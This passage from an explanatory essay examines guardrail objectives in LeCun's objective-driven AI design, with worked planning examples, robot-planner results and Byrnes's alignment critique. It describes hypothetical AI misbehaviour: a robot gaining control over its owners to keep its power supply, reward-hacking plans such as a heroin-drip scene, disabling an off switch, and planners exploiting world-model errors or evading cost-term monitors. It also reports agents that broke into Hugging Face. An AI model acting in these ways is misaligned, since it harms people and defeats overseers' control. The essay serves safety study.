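To look for preferences, researchers could train a probe on the model's latent state to predict whether the people in a scene would object to what is happening, using only frames from before anyone reacts. They could train it on scenes of spilled drinks and broken plates, then test it on a scene of somebody reading a flatmate's diary. If the probe still worked, and worked much better than one trained on an untrained network, the model would contain something more general than the look of spills and broken plates. The model might not use this information, as with the agents that remembered their partner's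 speed without needing it. To check, researchers could shift the latent state in the direction that the probe associates with objecting and see whether the model then predicts that the flatmate will snatch the diary back.

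## What is a guardrail objective, and how does an objective-driven agent use it?

Designers can write some of what people object to into the agent's cost function by hand, as with the penalty for dismantling a jigsaw, without waiting for a world model to learn it. That penalty was fixed, but a guardrail objective can also impose one that grows as the predicted situation becomes more dangerous, for example as a blade gets closer to a person.

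### The cost module in LeCun's design

LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, describes the cost as a measure of the agent's "discomfort". For any state s, it has two parts:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

IC is the intrinsic cost, which designers hard-wire and training can't change. TC, the trainable cost, is the critic. Each is a weighted sum of separate terms, so the intrinsic cost is:

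IC(s) = u₁ × IC₁(s) + u₂ × IC₂(s) + …

A robot's terms might measure excessive force on its joints, dangerous heat or a low battery. LeCun wants these terms to stay fixed so that the agent's behaviour can't drift in a bad direction as it learns.

The critic learns to predict the intrinsic cost. While the agent acts or plans, its memory stores each state together with the time and the intrinsic cost. Training then takes a stored state s, looks up the intrinsic cost some time later, and reduces:

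critic loss = (IC(later state) − TC(s))²

If people chopping vegetables often step back without looking, the critic can learn that waiting right behind someone who is chopping leads to a high cost a few seconds later. But a critic trained this way learns nothing about jigsaws unless some intrinsic term responds to them. LeCun also mentions training part of the critic by having the agent watch experts and infer what objective they seem to be pursuing. That part could in principle learn things that nobody wrote down.

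The configurator, which prepares the other modules for a task, sets the weights of all these terms. The weight on the function that measures how close the blade is to a person can therefore change from one task to the next, but the function itself never changes.

If the task and the guardrails have separate terms, the planner's total over the predicted states is:

total cost = Σ over t [task cost(sₜ) + w₁ × guardrail₁(sₜ) + w₂ × guardrail₂(sₜ) + …]

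Every module in the design is differentiable, so the agent can calculate how a slight change to any action would affect the total, and use this to improve its plan gradually. The method works best if guardrails change smoothly. If the penalty is the same at every distance within 1.5 metres of a person, moving from 0.5 metres away to 0.6 doesn't improve the total, even though 0.6 is better. LeCun notes that objectives with sudden jumps may need other search methods.

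Designers could instead program the behaviour directly, with a rule such as "stop when a person is within a metre". LeCun argues that objectives are easier to engineer and more robust, because the agent can find a new way to satisfy them when something unexpected happens. A robot that follows the stopping rule might stop in a doorway and trap someone, while a robot with an objective to keep its distance from people would back away.

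However, a guardrail directly affects the agent's actions only when the agent plans. LeCun's agent also has a faster mode, in which a policy turns the current state into an action without using the world model or the cost. The agent trains this policy to imitate its earlier plans. A robot that had learned to cross the kitchen around adults might then cross it the same way around a toddler, without calculating the cost.

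### A knife, a man at the sink and three routes

One of LeCun's own examples of a guardrail is that a robot shouldn't swing its arm around near people, especially while holding a kitchen knife, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*. Suppose a robot has to carry a knife across a kitchen, and a man is rinsing a pan at the sink beside the shortest route. Each second until the knife arrives costs 1. The guardrail applies when the knife is less than 1.5 metres from the man:

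guardrail cost per second = w × (1.5 − distance in metres)

The robot considers three plans:

- It can pass close to him. This takes 6 seconds, and for 2 of them the knife is 0.5 metres away. The cost is 6 + 2w.
- It can go round the table. This takes 10 seconds, with 2 of them at 1.25 metres. The cost is 10 + 0.5w.
- It can wait. The world model predicts that he will leave in 9 seconds, after which the crossing takes 6. The cost is 15.

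| Weight w | Pass close | Detour | Wait | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 10.5 | 15 | passes close |
| 6 | 18 | 13 | 15 | takes the detour |
| 20 | 46 | 20 | 15 | waits |

The robot switches to the detour when w exceeds about 2.7 and to waiting when it exceeds 10. The weight sets how much delay the robot will accept to avoid danger. When w is 6, a second with the knife half a metre from the man counts as much as arriving 6 seconds late. Somebody has to choose w, and nothing in the robot's training would show that the choice was wrong.

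The choice also depends on how well the robot predicts people. If the world model predicted that the man would stay at the sink for five minutes, the penalty for waiting would be 306, and the robot would take the detour even at a weight of 20. If the model wrongly predicted that he would step away from the route immediately, passing would look harmless at any weight.

### Penalties, hard limits and budgets

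With a weighted penalty, a sufficiently urgent task can always outweigh the danger. Suppose delivering the knife becomes ten times as urgent, so each second adds 10 to the objective. At a penalty weight of 6, the totals are 72 for passing close, 103 for the detour and 150 for waiting. The robot chooses the lowest total and passes within half a metre of the man.

A hard constraint prevents this. The planner solves a different problem:

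minimise Σ task cost(sₜ), subject to guardrail(sₜ) ≤ limit at every t

If the limit is that the knife must stay at least a metre away, the robot isn't allowed to pass at half a metre. It takes the detour however urgent the task is, because urgency can only affect its choice among plans that satisfy the limit.

A hard constraint can be impossible to meet. If the man turns round and walks up to the robot, every available action may leave the knife less than a metre from him. The designers therefore need a fallback, such as choosing the plan that breaks the limit least, whereas with a penalty the planner can always choose a plan. The planner also has to rely on predicted distances, which can be wrong. The model may predict 1.25 metres when the man is about to step backwards. A designer can widen the margin or require the limit to hold in, say, 99% of the predicted futures, but then has to decide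 how much risk is acceptable.

Many learning systems use something in between, a budget for the average. In this example, the exposure on one trip is the guardrail cost without its weight, which is 2 for passing close and 0.5 for the detour. Suppose the designers allow an average of 1 per trip. The system treats the weight as a variable λ, known as a Lagrange multiplier, and adjusts it after each trip:

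new λ = old λ + step size × (exposure − budget), but never below 0

While the robot keeps passing close, its exposure is above the budget and λ rises. Once λ is above 2.7, the robot takes the detour instead. The detour's exposure is below the budget, so λ falls until the robot goes back to passing close. In the long run, it would pass close on about one trip in three, which brings its average exposure to exactly 1. That meets the budget, but the man at the sink might reasonably have expected the limit to apply to every trip.

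### What LeCun would put in the guardrails

In 2022, LeCun suggested that a robot's intrinsic cost might include social drives. These drives could make the robot seek people's company and find their praise rewarding and their pain unpleasant. The robot could also feel "good", meaning its cost would be low, when it perceived joy in people nearby. LeCun listed curiosity and a drive to stand up and walk as other possibilities.

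He also suggested a high penalty for wielding dangerous tools, but terms of this kind can interact. If the robot in the kitchen gets a penalty of 2 for every second it holds the knife, then at a weight of 6 the total penalty is 30 for passing close, 33 for the detour and 45 for waiting with the knife in hand. The extra guardrail makes the robot hurry past the man instead of going round the table. This effect depends on whether the planner considers putting the knife down while it waits. If it does, the robot chooses that plan, because its total penalty is only 27.

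In later lectures on what he calls objective-driven AI, LeCun has shown the guardrails separately from the task objective, as immutable terms that ensure safety. The change matters because in the 2022 design the terms are immutable but the configurator can adjust their weights. If it lowered the weight on distance from 6 to 1 for an urgent task, the robot would pass close to the man with the guardrail term unchanged. For a guardrail to be immutable in practice, its weight would have to be fixed too, at least relative to the weight on the task objective.

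*Steering the future of AI*, Digital Watch's summary of a July 2025 session, reports LeCun's view that built-in guardrails would make future systems safe by construction, and that careful engineering and regulation could manage the risk as they do for airplanes. In Seoul in October 2026, he said that developing AI under proper safety standards is safer than building jets, according to *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026).

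LeCun made his most specific proposal in an August 2025 LinkedIn post, replying to Geoffrey Hinton's call for AI with "maternal instincts", which Rogelberg (2025) reported in *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models*. LeCun described Hinton's idea as a simplified version of his own. TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts* quotes the post, in which he wanted to hardwire AI systems so that they could only act to complete the objectives people give them, "subject to guardrails". That phrase suggests hard constraints more than the weighted sum he described in 2022, though he may not have meant it so exactly in a short post.

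The post named submission to humans and empathy as the two main guardrails, along with many simple ones such as not running people over. Empathy resembles the earlier social drives, but submission was not among them. The two men also disagree about submission, since Hinton had argued, as The Decoder reports, that trying to keep machines permanently subservient wouldn't work. Neither guardrail comes with a formula. The knife term needs only two positions, but an empathy term would need part of the latent state to track how people feel. One of the main objections to the design is that designers may not be able to supply this.

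In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, an interview published in Fortune on 1 October 2026, Forlini (2026) asked LeCun about recent incidents in which AI agents went out of control, including one in July in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. LeCun called the incidents "totally preventable" and blamed poor oversight and badly designed sandboxes, the isolated environments that were supposed to contain the agents. He said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do." Guardrail objectives are also meant to prevent this kind of failure, in which an agent pursues its assigned goal by harmful means. They are supposed to stop the agent from choosing a harmful plan, rather than block the plan from outside as a sandbox does.

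AMI Labs, where LeCun now works on the design, plans to work in industrial process control, robotics, wearable devices and health care, according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026). Guardrails should be easiest to write for industrial processes, where much of the danger comes from temperatures or pressures that sensors already measure. A care robot's guardrails would need many more terms that refer to people.

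### V-JEPA 2-AC: a planner with no term for people

Working planners have much simpler objectives. In *V-JEPA 2* (2025), Assran, Bardes, LeCun and colleagues trained an encoder on video and froze it. They then trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of robot-arm video. Given the current frame and a movement of the arm, the predictor outputs the encoding of the next frame. They call the combined system V-JEPA 2-AC, for "action-conditioned".

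The user gives the robot its task as a photograph of the desired result. The cost of a sequence of T actions is:

cost = ‖predicted encoding after T actions − encoding of the goal photograph‖₁

The planner scores each possible movement by summing the absolute differences between two lists of 360,448 numbers. It samples 800 movements, keeps those with the lowest scores, samples again around those, and repeats this ten times. Choosing each movement takes 16 seconds.

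Assran and colleagues tested the system in two laboratories that didn't appear in its training data, with ten attempts per task in each. They compared it with Octo, a model that learns from demonstrations to output actions directly.

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Move the arm to a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
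| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it elsewhere | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it elsewhere | 65% | 10% |

These are good results for so little robot data, but for the pick-and-place tasks, the researchers gave the robot two extra photographs showing the intermediate steps. They did this because, as sequences get longer, its predictions become less accurate and the number of possible plans grows exponentially. They also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well.

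The cost contains no term about people. The planner has one hard constraint, which limits each movement to about 13 centimetres, but the researchers imposed it because the training data contained few larger movements. The cost also compares only the last predicted state with the photograph. Over a longer sequence, a plan in which the arm hit someone's coffee cup could have the same cost as one in which it went around the cup, if both ended in similar pictures. LeCun's 2022 formula adds up the cost of every state, so it could penalise what happens along the way.

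The photograph can also have side effects. If it shows a woman sitting at the table, a plan predicted to drive her away would have a higher cost. If she is at the table now but not in the photograph, her presence would add to the cost, so a plan predicted to make her leave would have a lower one. This probably made no difference in the experiments, since a predictor trained on short clips of a tabletop arm is unlikely to have learned how people react to the arm. It could become a real problem with a better predictor and the same cost.

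The encoder contains some information about people. Assran and colleagues trained a probe on V-JEPA 2 to predict what a person cooking in a kitchen would do one second later, from a list of 3,568 actions. The correct action was among the probe's top five guesses 39.7% of the time, averaged over action types, compared with 27.6% for the best earlier system. The robot's planner can't use this information directly, because its objective refers only to the goal photograph.

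### SafeDreamer: planning under a safety cost

SafeDreamer, which Weidong Huang, Jiaming Ji and colleagues presented in 2023, does have a separate safety cost. It builds on the third version of Dreamer and adds a network that predicts safety violations alongside the one that predicts reward. When it plans, it imagines many action sequences and estimates the reward and safety cost of each. If enough sequences stay within the safety limit, it chooses among them by reward. If too few do, it looks for those with the lowest safety cost, so it can still choose a plan when none meets the limit. Some versions also use a Lagrange multiplier, like the λ in the kitchen example.

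SafeDreamer kept its safety cost close to zero on a range of tasks in Safety-Gymnasium, where simulated robots have to reach goals or push objects while avoiding hazardous areas. In some of these tasks, it had only camera images as input. This is good evidence that a world-model agent can keep its safety cost low while still doing its task, at least when the simulator reports every violation.

A kitchen has no such simulator. In SafeDreamer, people wrote the rules for what counts as a violation, but the agent had to learn to recognise violations from examples, which it got by committing them. LeCun's intrinsic cost is supposed to be fixed from the start, which would avoid this. But it would have to be a hand-written function of a latent state that the agent learned, so even a term about a knife and a man would face the pointers problem.

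## Can hand-written guardrails replace a learned understanding of what people value?

An agent can follow a guardrail only if it can recognise what the guardrail refers to. To obey a limit on how fast a robot's arm may swing, it needs to recognise only the arm's speed, but to obey a rule against harming people, it has to recognise harm.

| Guardrail | What the agent has to recognise | Kind |
|---|---|---|
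| Keep the arm below a set speed | How fast the arm is moving | physical |
| Keep the knife 1.5 metres from people | Where the knife and the people are | physical |
| Don't run people over | People in any posture, and the robot's own path | physical |
| Don't harm people | Which changes leave somebody worse off | evaluative |
| Obey people | What a speaker meant | evaluative |
| Be glad at people's joy | Whether somebody is glad | evaluative |

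Physical guardrails can be hard to write. No formula picks out people in a camera image, so even "don't run people over" needs a learned detector. But people rarely disagree about where a person is standing, so engineers can film thousands of streets and count the detector's mistakes. When a physical guardrail fails, the missing information is also physical. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026), a paper on repairing faulty world models, mentions a robotaxi that failed to model a pedestrian trapped beneath it and drove on, dragging the person along. The car could have stopped using the pedestrian's location, without any information about the pedestrian's wishes.

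A physical guardrail can also contain a value judgment that people made in advance. In 2016, the International Organization for Standardization published limits on how hard a robot working beside people may press on each part of the body. The limits draw on an experiment in which researchers pressed on volunteers until it began to hurt. A robot needs only a force sensor to stay within these limits, because people have already decided how much force is too much.

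### A cut, a fall and a coat

A guardrail that forbids any blade from entering a human body is sensible in a kitchen, but it would stop a surgical robot from removing an inflamed appendix. The designers could make an exception for operating theatres, but then the robot could remove a healthy kidney from the wrong patient without breaking the rule. The blade, the depth of the cut and the bleeding might look much the same whether or not the patient needs the operation and has agreed to it.

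Another guardrail might require a care robot to prevent falls. An 82-year-old man who has picked his own apples every autumn for years asks it to hold the ladder. A robot that minimised his chance of falling would take the ladder away. Taking it away would be right if his four-year-old great-grandson were climbing, even if the risk of a fall were the same. To treat them differently, the robot would have to recognise that the old man understands the danger and would rather accept it than stop climbing.

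A robot that obeys an order can still do something the person doesn't want, although obedience seems easier to define because the robot can compare what it does with what somebody said. Suppose a man leaves for work and tells the robot to wash his coat, and the robot's camera recorded him putting his passport in the pocket the night before. He would withdraw the order if anyone reminded him about the passport. A rule about checking pockets would save it, but wouldn't help when he asks the robot to preheat the oven where his wife has hidden his birthday present.

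Designers can keep adding exceptions to the guardrails, and that may be enough for a machine with a narrow job. A robot that welds car doors doesn't need a concept of consent. For a household robot, the list would never be complete, so designers would have to train a detector on examples of harm, or of orders people would take back. That detector would be a learned form of value understanding. In LeCun's design, it would be part of the intrinsic cost, which can't learn anything further.

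### Byrnes's critique of the intrinsic cost

Byrnes (2023), in *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, goes through LeCun's suggestions for the intrinsic cost module one by one. He argues that an agent built on them would probably be motivated to escape human control. He also argues that nobody knows how to write a safe intrinsic cost, though he doesn't claim that writing one is impossible.

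Some of the suggested drives directly favour gaining control. If the intrinsic cost rises as the battery runs down, and the world model predicts that people might not always recharge the robot, then plans that secure its power supply have a lower cost. The robot could charm its owners into recharging it, or gain enough control that it never has to ask them. A robot that avoids pain or seeks novelty has a similar incentive, because people might damage it or give it nothing new to look at.

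Byrnes objects to leaving these drives out because the agent may need curiosity to learn at all. LeCun does seem to want curiosity. In the interview with him and Manyika, he said that future AI systems should be able to tell which of their predictions are uncertain, and should respond to uncertainty by taking the action and seeing what happens. Byrnes adds that useful goals, such as designing a better solar cell, create the same incentive to gain control. He says people who feel hunger, pain and curiosity can still make good colleagues because most of them also have built-in motives for kindness. A sociopath has the other drives without these motives, and treating him well doesn't make him kind. These concerns apply only to agents that plan far enough ahead for control to be useful, unlike a robot that chooses one arm movement at a time.

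LeCun's empathy term is supposed to make the robot kind, but he described it in only a few phrases, so Byrnes had to guess how it would work. In Byrnes's version, the robot first records video while moving roughly at random. Paid raters then score the frames from 1 to 10 on five questions: whether the robot is interacting with people, whether people nearby are feeling joy, whether the robot has company, whether somebody is praising it, and whether somebody is in pain. A network learns to predict a weighted average of the scores, with a negative weight on pain. The designers then freeze this network and add its output to the intrinsic cost.

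Byrnes then imagines a robot that has strapped people into beds and put them on a permanent heroin drip, so that they keep thanking it in their delirium. If all five questions have equal weight and the pain score is subtracted, this scene could score 10 on four questions and 1 for pain, a total of 39. A quiet evening in which a woman does a jigsaw and ignores the robot might get 2 for interaction, 4 for joy, 10 for company, 1 for praise and 1 for pain, a total of 16. Byrnes sees no strong reason to believe the robot wouldn't do something like the heroin scene, though he doesn't say it would necessarily buy heroin.

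Raters who saw the heroin scene would presumably give it a terrible score, and the designers could retrain the network before freezing it. But people can rate only the scenes somebody thinks to show them, and the network has to extend their ratings to scenes unlike any of those. The critic similarly has to judge plans unlike anything the agent has tried.

Any learned system makes some mistakes on unfamiliar inputs. The planner makes them worse because it searches for the plan that scores best, and a plan can score well because it is good or because the network has misjudged it. In one of Byrnes's examples, the robot finds that films of happy people lower its cost and starts making its own. It then finds that an odd texture in the picture lowers the cost even more.

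The more plans the planner compares, the more the network tends to overrate the winner. Suppose all the plans are equally good and the network's scoring errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point. If the planner compares 10 plans, the winner's score will be too high by 1.5 points on average. With 1,000 plans, it will be too high by 3.2 points, and with a million, by 4.9. A plan that was 2 points better than the others would usually win against 10 rivals but almost never against a million.

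### A fixed cost and a changing latent state

The intrinsic cost stays fixed, but the latent states it takes as input change because the encoder that produces them keeps learning. A commenter on the essay *Safety Implications of LeCun’s path to machine intelligence* asks how designers could reliably point to anything in a world model that may keep changing.

In LeWorldModel, the simple JEPA with two loss terms, the encoder could rotate all its embeddings without changing either term, as long as the predictor adjusted to match. This is because the prediction loss depends only on the distances between embeddings, and the other term only requires them to spread out evenly in every direction. Suppose one coordinate stands for the knife's distance from the nearest person and another for the temperature of the hob. After a 90-degree rotation, the model would predict as well as before, but a guardrail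 that read the distance coordinate would now respond to the hob's temperature. Further training is unlikely to swap two coordinates exactly, but the loss doesn't prevent gradual drift.

Designers could freeze the encoder, as Assran and colleagues did for their robot arm. The guardrail would then keep its meaning, but the agent couldn't learn to perceive anything new. They could also recalibrate the guardrail on labelled scenes whenever the encoder changed, but then the guardrail would no longer be fixed. A separate distance sensor could measure how far away the man is now, but the planner needs a prediction of how far away he will be in three seconds, which only the world model can provide.

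### Planners that exploit errors in the world model

A planner that searches harder can exploit errors in the world model as well as errors in the cost function. Tian, Wen and Li (2026) measured this in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* by testing planners like V-JEPA 2-AC's, which look for the actions whose predicted result is closest to a picture of the goal. The standard planner refines its plan over 30 rounds of sampling, and they ran the current plan in a simulator after each round.

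In one task, the agent had to get through a door into another room. The plan solved 56% of problems after 11 rounds, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while its predicted cost kept falling. Tian and colleagues tried 13 combinations of world model, task and planner, including several with LeWorldModel. In seven of them, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%.

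The world model's predictions showed almost no sign that a plan would fail. On the door task, for all but one of the failing plans, the predicted final state was as close to the training data as a real frame would be. Keeping every action within the range seen in training raised success on this task to 52%. The same limit didn't help in a task with a robot arm and a cube, because the planner combined ordinary actions into sequences whose results the model predicted incorrectly.

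This is good evidence for the mechanism Byrnes describes, although the size of the effect varied a lot and no people were involved. Tian and colleagues also tested a repair. They trained a small network to infer, from two successive predicted states, the overall movement between them, and then penalised plans whose actions didn't add up to that movement. Success on the door task rose from 39% to 76%, and across the tasks planning took at most 3.1% longer. But this check only finds plans whose actions don't fit their predicted results. In the heroin scene they would fit, because the drip really would make people thank the robot, so the check couldn't detect that the cost function had scored the scene wrongly.

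*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that errors of this kind are very hard to avoid altogether. Write J for the total reward that a policy earns on average, with later rewards discounted. The paper defines a model as exploitable if there are two policies A and B such that:

J(A) > J(B) in reality, but J(B) > J(A) in the model

By the theorem, if an agent can choose from a continuous range of policies, any model that treats some unequal policies as equal must also rank some worse policy above a better one, unless it rates them all the same. The theorem also covers objectives, for which Joar Skalse and colleagues had proved the same result in 2022. An empathy term that doesn't rank policies exactly by their effect on human welfare must therefore rank some worse policy above a better one, unless it rates them all the same.

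Many of these reversals may be too small to matter, so the paper also works out how far ahead an agent can plan without large ones. Suppose the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, and the model puts at most a share δ of its probability on the wrong next states. Reality and the model then can't disagree about a pair of policies by more than ε each as long as the effective horizon, which is 1/(1 − discount factor), is shorter than:

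√(ε/δ) steps

If the model misplaces 0.1% of its probability and the designers can accept reversals of 0.1, the agent can plan about 10 steps ahead. To plan 100 steps ahead, it would need a model a hundred times as accurate. These are worst-case guarantees for a world with finitely many states, so a real agent might do much better. But they explain why a small error that hardly matters for a single movement can matter a lot when a robot plans a whole afternoon.

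Bhamidipaty and colleagues try to repair the model itself with human judgments. In their method, RENEW, a person sees two imagined sequences and chooses the more realistic one, and training then raises the probability the model assigns to it. The question has to be about realism. In a maze, an imagined path that cuts through a wall reaches the goal sooner, so a person asked which path was better might reward the error. The questions focus on situations where several versions of the model disagree. With 1,600 labels, the method raised the share of correct predictions in a ten-by-ten maze from 87.6% to 97.2%.

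A program that knew the right answers supplied these labels, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works when people supply them. Most people would notice a hand passing through a table, but only someone who knew the woman would notice that a model is wrong to predict she will laugh at finding her jigsaw back in its box.

### Instincts, laws and turbojets

LeCun's best answer to the objection that nobody can write such a cost function is that evolution has already done it. The Decoder reports that in his August 2025 post, he compared guardrails to animals' instincts and drives. Parental instinct makes animals care for their young and sometimes defer to them. As a side effect, he wrote, people and many other species also protect helpless creatures of other species, even ones they might otherwise eat.

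Genes can't list every situation in which one person should help another, so a fairly compact set of inborn drives must be able to make an intelligent creature care about others. Byrnes agrees that this is possible, since most people's brains do it, but he objects that nobody understands these drives well enough to program them.

Instincts can also fail in the way he describes. A reed warbler feeds the chick that begs in its nest, and a cuckoo chick's begging call sounds like a whole brood. The warbler keeps feeding the cuckoo even after it has pushed the warbler's own young out of the nest. Cuckoos evolved this call over a very long time, whereas a planner searching for errors in an empathy term might need only seconds. LeCun's example of animals that people both protect and eat isn't entirely reassuring either.

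*Don't Fear the Terminator* (LeCun, 2019) also argues from evolution, saying that AI is unlikely to seek power because it never had to evolve and so has no survival instinct or resulting urge to dominate others. This is a fair reply to anyone who expects machines to share human ambitions, but it doesn't address Byrnes's example, in which the robot secures its power supply only as a means of minimizing its cost function.

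LeCun has also compared guardrails to laws. In a Financial Times interview described in CoinGeek's *Fear of AI becoming threat to humanity is preposterous*, he proposed encoding "moral character" in machines to govern them as laws and morality govern people. Legal scholars have taken up a similar idea; for example, *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law* (Boeglin, 2026) argues for a "law-first" approach to alignment. Law shows that rules can be useful even though nobody has fully defined harm. Legislators set a numerical limit for speed, but when a number won't work they use terms such as "reasonable force". Judges and juries then decide what was reasonable, using their own understanding of what people value. A robot with half a second to decide how firmly to hold a struggling patient would need some of that understanding itself.

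LeCun's argument from engineering is probably stronger. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes him as saying that worrying about superhuman AI today is like worrying about turbojets in 1920. He expects AI to become safe through "a process of iterative refinement". Nobody could have written good safety rules for jet engines before building one. World-model agents are still weak enough that most of their failures are harmless. In a good example of refinement, Tian and colleagues measured a fault, traced part of it to mislabelled positions in the training data, and greatly reduced the fault with a small extra network.

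However, engineers can refine guardrails only if they notice failures. Tian and colleagues could count failures because the simulator showed which side of the wall the agent ended up on. If a robot with a drive for praise kept interrupting a woman's visitors until they stopped coming, no simulator would record the failure. Even where engineers can count failures, *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* predicts that testing will be expensive, as it is for self-driving cars. Its rule of thumb is that going from 99% to 99.9% reliability costs about ten times as much.

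Iteration also conflicts with LeCun's 2022 paper, which requires that neither learning nor outside modification can change the intrinsic cost, so engineers could not refine it. A sensible compromise would be to keep the cost fixed while the agent runs and let engineers replace it periodically, after testing and outside review. Errors would take longer to fix, but neither the agent's learning nor one careless engineer could quickly change the agent's drives.

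### Inspecting plans before the robot acts

A separate world model may make an agent easier to check. *Safety Implications of LeCun’s path to machine intelligence* argues that such an agent plans explicitly, so engineers who could decode its latent states would see what it was about to do and could block any plan that led to a catastrophe. A person could do the checking, so the agent wouldn't have to understand values. In the table-clearing example, the robot could show the woman a picture of the bare table, and she would reject the plan.

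Her veto would be only as reliable as the prediction, though. In Tian and colleagues' experiments, the model predicted that the failing plans would reach the goal, so someone checking the predictions would have approved them. A household robot also makes too many plans for anyone to check them all. A program would have to choose which ones to show her, and to choose well it would need some idea of what she might mind.

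The modules may not stay separate either. The essay warns that if designers train them together, the world model could learn policies as well as predictions. A commenter on Byrnes's critique thinks a hidden planner inside the world model is quite unlikely in agents of this type, and that designers could guard against it.

Designers could also monitor which terms give a plan its low cost. The monitor would learn how much the terms about people usually contribute in each kind of situation, compared with terms such as battery charge. Saving energy would matter most for small arm movements, while the people in the house would matter most in the plan for a whole day. If battery charge dominated a day's plan instead, the agent would have to plan again. This might well catch a robot that was planning to secure its own power supply. It would miss the heroin plan, because nearly all of that plan's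 low cost comes from the terms about people.

A perfectly obedient robot would be dangerous in the hands of anyone with bad intentions. A robot with such a mixture of motives would be safer in this respect, but the terms about people in its objective would still have to be right.

### Penalising side effects

Designers could try to avoid the subject of values altogether by penalising the agent for changes that nobody asked for. In 2018, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind proposed a measure called relative reachability. It compares the present state with the one that would exist if the agent had done nothing, and asks how much harder it has become to reach other states:

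penalty = average over states s of max(0, R(s if idle) − R(s now))

R(s) measures how easily the agent can reach state s. It is 1 if the agent is already there, shrinks by a constant factor for every step the agent would need, and is 0 if the agent can't get there.

The household robot boxed the jigsaw because that plan had a cost of 3, while leaving the puzzle on the table had a cost of 12. Suppose 200 of the puzzle's 300 pieces are in place. In one step, the robot can add a piece, remove a piece, or tip the whole puzzle into its box, and R shrinks by 1% per step. For simplicity, the table lists only three states of the puzzle.

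| State of the puzzle | R if the robot does nothing | R after boxing the puzzle | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| In its box | 0.99 | 1 | 0 |
| Two-thirds done | 1 | 0.13 | 0.87 |
| Finished | 0.37 | 0.05 | 0.32 |

The average loss is 0.39. If the designers give the penalty a weight of 50, it raises the plan's cost by about 20, from 3 to 23, and the robot leaves the puzzle alone without having been told about jigsaws. The same calculation would protect the half-sorted stamp collection and the child's row of pebbles. Carrying the plates out would add very little to the cost, because the robot could soon bring them back.

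A week later, the woman finishes the puzzle and asks the robot to glue it to a board to hang on the wall. Not doing so would lower the robot's score by 10. Before the gluing, R is 0.99 for the puzzle in its box and 0.37 for the puzzle two-thirds done. Afterwards both are 0, because the pieces can't be separated. The average loss is 0.45 and the penalty is 23, so the robot doesn't glue the puzzle. Changing the weight wouldn't help, because the designers need a weight above 22.8 to protect the unfinished puzzle, and any weight above 22.1 prevents the gluing. Frying an egg or cutting somebody's hair is just as irreversible.

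Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed a related measure, attainable utility preservation, in 2019. The agent has a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random, and estimates how well it could achieve each of them after an action and after doing nothing:

penalty = Σ |Q(goal, action) − Q(goal, doing nothing)|

Q is the agent's expected success at a goal. Because the formula uses the absolute difference, it penalises the agent for gaining abilities as well as for losing them. Suppose somebody is about to switch the agent off, which would reduce its success at every goal to 0. If the agent disabled the switch, it could achieve each of five goals with a probability of 0.8, so the penalty would be 4. The penalty therefore discourages the agent from seeking control, which is what worries Byrnes, and it does so without describing any human value. In small grid worlds, agents with this penalty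 left their off switch working. A year later, Turner and colleagues found that a single random auxiliary goal was enough to prevent many side effects in SafeLife, a more complicated game.

Penalties of this kind are useful where designers can't list everything that matters, but they miss some harms. A robot that read the woman's diary and put it back in the drawer could still do everything it could do before, so it would incur no penalty. The calculation also depends on the latent state, so if that state doesn't record the order of the pebbles, the robot can scatter them without penalty.

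The designers could get the puzzle glued by raising the penalty for an unmet request from 10 to 50. The robot would then glue it, since the penalty for gluing is only 23. But somebody had also asked the robot to clear the table. Leaving the unfinished puzzle there would now carry a penalty of 52, and boxing it only 23, so the robot would box it. To glue the finished puzzle but leave the unfinished one alone, the robot would have to know that the woman wanted the glue to be permanent, and that whoever asked for a clear table hadn't been thinking of the puzzle.

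## What changes when human feedback or a language model is added?

Designers can show the woman what the robot might do and ask which outcome she prefers, instead of having to write down that she wants her finished puzzle glued and her unfinished one left alone. People often recognise a bad outcome that they would never have thought to rule out, and a world model can generate outcomes to show them before the robot acts.

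### Turning comparisons into a reward

Suppose the robot's world model generates two clips of the evening. In clip A, the robot takes the dishes out and leaves the unfinished puzzle on the table. In clip B, it also puts the puzzle in its box. A separate network, the reward model, gives each step of a clip a number, and R is the clip's total. The Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for ranking things by paired comparisons, converts the totals into a probability that she will choose A:

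P(A preferred) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

Before training, the reward model might give A a total of 1 and B a total of 2, so it predicts a 27% chance that she chooses A. If she chooses A, the loss is −ln 0.27, or 1.31. Training then raises A's total and lowers B's. Once they reach 2.5 and 0.5, the predicted chance is 88% and the loss is 0.13. After training on many such answers, the planner searches for the actions with the highest predicted reward, just as it would with a hand-written objective.

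The formula depends only on the difference between the two totals. If the woman chooses A, she might like A, or she might hate both and find B slightly worse.

*Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (2023) describes a robot that learns in this way from clips generated by its own model. The paper assumes that people's answers reflect a true reward function that the robot can't observe. The man who sets his alarm for six and watches television until one would be a difficult case, because he might choose the clip with the television off if asked at breakfast and the clip with it on if asked at midnight.

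### Asking about things that haven't happened

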